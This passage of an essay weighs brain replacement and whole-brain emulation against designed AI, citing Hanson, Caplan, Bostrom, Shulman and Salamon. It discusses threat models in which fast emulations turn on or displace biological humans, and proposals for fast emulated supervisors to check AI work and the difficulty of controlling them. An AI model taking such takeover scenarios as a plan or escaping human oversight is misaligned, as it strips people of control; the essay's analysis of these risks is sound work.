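Hanson is fairly optimistic about people who keep their biological brains. They would earn no wages, but they could get rich as the economy grew if they owned shares or land. He compares them to today's retirees, whom younger people rarely kill or rob, and expects ems to feel grateful to them without respecting them. *Superintelligence 18*, a post for a group reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, makes a similar prediction for humans who have investments, provided that nobody takes too much of their wealth.

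Caplan disagrees in his 2016 Econlib assessment of Hanson's book. He thinks humans would stay in charge of machines that were psychologically like robots, but that human-like ems would probably do terrible things to humans. Ems that think very fast go through many generations in one human lifetime, so a small risk of conflict in each generation adds up. At a thousand times human speed, a 25-year generation lasts about nine days. If each generation had a 0.1% chance of turning on biological humans, the chance that at least one would do so within 25 calendar years would be about 63% (1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>).

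That calculation assumes the risk depends on how much time the ems experience. Armies and factories take calendar time to build, so the true risk could be much lower, although a cyberattack needs neither. Bostrom and Shulman share this worry about wars, revolutions and expropriations, and conclude that humans would be secure only under an extremely stable peace.

If Caplan is right, replacement could make things worse for everyone who declines it. People who replaced their brains to avoid losing control to machines might take control from everyone else, and they would still have human rivalries and resentments.

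Hanson suggests mixing the two groups as thoroughly as possible, since groups that live and work together fight less often than groups that live apart. Gradual replacement has an advantage here over scanning strangers and copying them, because patients would start out with biological spouses, children and colleagues. But these relationships would be hard to maintain at full speed. Someone thinking a thousand times faster would live through almost three years between one family breakfast and the next. They could slow down to join in, but for each hour of conversation they would lose about six weeks of the thinking they had the operation to do.

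### A dilemma

Bostrom thinks that if competition favours minds without consciousness or joy, only a "singleton" could prevent that outcome. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic world government or a stable alliance of the leading states. It could tax people who outsourced their thinking and subsidise those who didn't. A single country that tried this would fall behind its rivals and eventually have to give it up. Shulman likewise expects superorganisms to dominate unless some form of global governance prevents it.

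These writers' arguments create a dilemma for the second step, though none of them puts it this way. If the world cannot coordinate, people with synthetic brains will probably lose their place to designed AI or to large numbers of copies, or else change so much to keep up that they are no longer the people who chose the operation. If the world can coordinate well enough to limit copying, inspect computers and reserve some wealth and power for minds that cannot compete, it could probably protect people with biological brains in the same way, and replacement would be unnecessary for keeping people in control.

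In an intermediate case, institutions might be strong enough to protect minds that can almost keep up with AI, but too weak to protect minds a thousand times slower. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 35% chance that the world could protect everyone, a 50% chance that it could protect nobody, and a 15% chance that it could protect only people with synthetic brains. Replacement would then raise a person's chance of keeping their place from 35% to 50%. If the reader thought the intermediate case very unlikely, replacement would barely raise that chance.

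The best reply is that people with synthetic brains could help bring about the coordination everyone needs. When AI does months of work overnight, biological supervisors have to trust other machines to check it. Supervisors who thought as fast as the AI could examine the work themselves and understand its purpose, and they would still care about what humans care about.

Salamon makes a similar case for emulation in a talk on joint work with Shulman. She concedes that a world of emulations is "not a stable state", because emulated researchers could design AI faster than biological ones. But they could also use their speed to make that AI safe. If one project were four years ahead of its rivals, researchers running a thousand times faster would have 4,000 years to work on safety before anyone caught up. Shulman also suggests that emulations could help hostile countries keep a treaty. Joint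 teams of copies from both sides could inspect each country for violations, then return to an earlier saved state so that they took no other secrets home.

This is a serious answer to the dilemma because it treats coordination as something that people with artificial brains could improve. But much of it depends on whether they arrive in time. Salamon wanted emulation to come before human-level AI, and she was least certain that anyone could arrange this, since better hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI. People who finished replacing their brains after human-level AI arrived could still supervise it, but it would already be at work and might have designed their brains. To keep up as it improved, they would have to continue altering themselves, and Salamon warns that once people start editing brains, "the brains can become inhuman fast".

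The reply also requires far fewer operations than the second step, because a few thousand volunteers could supervise AI for everyone else. If biological voters could appoint and dismiss these supervisors, humans with unchanged brains might keep control in the strict sense. But the voters would depend on supervisors who thought a thousand times faster than they did, so controlling them would pose some of the same difficulties as controlling AI, although the supervisors' values would have started out human. This arrangement gives some people a reason to replace their brains, but it gives everyone else much less reason to do so.
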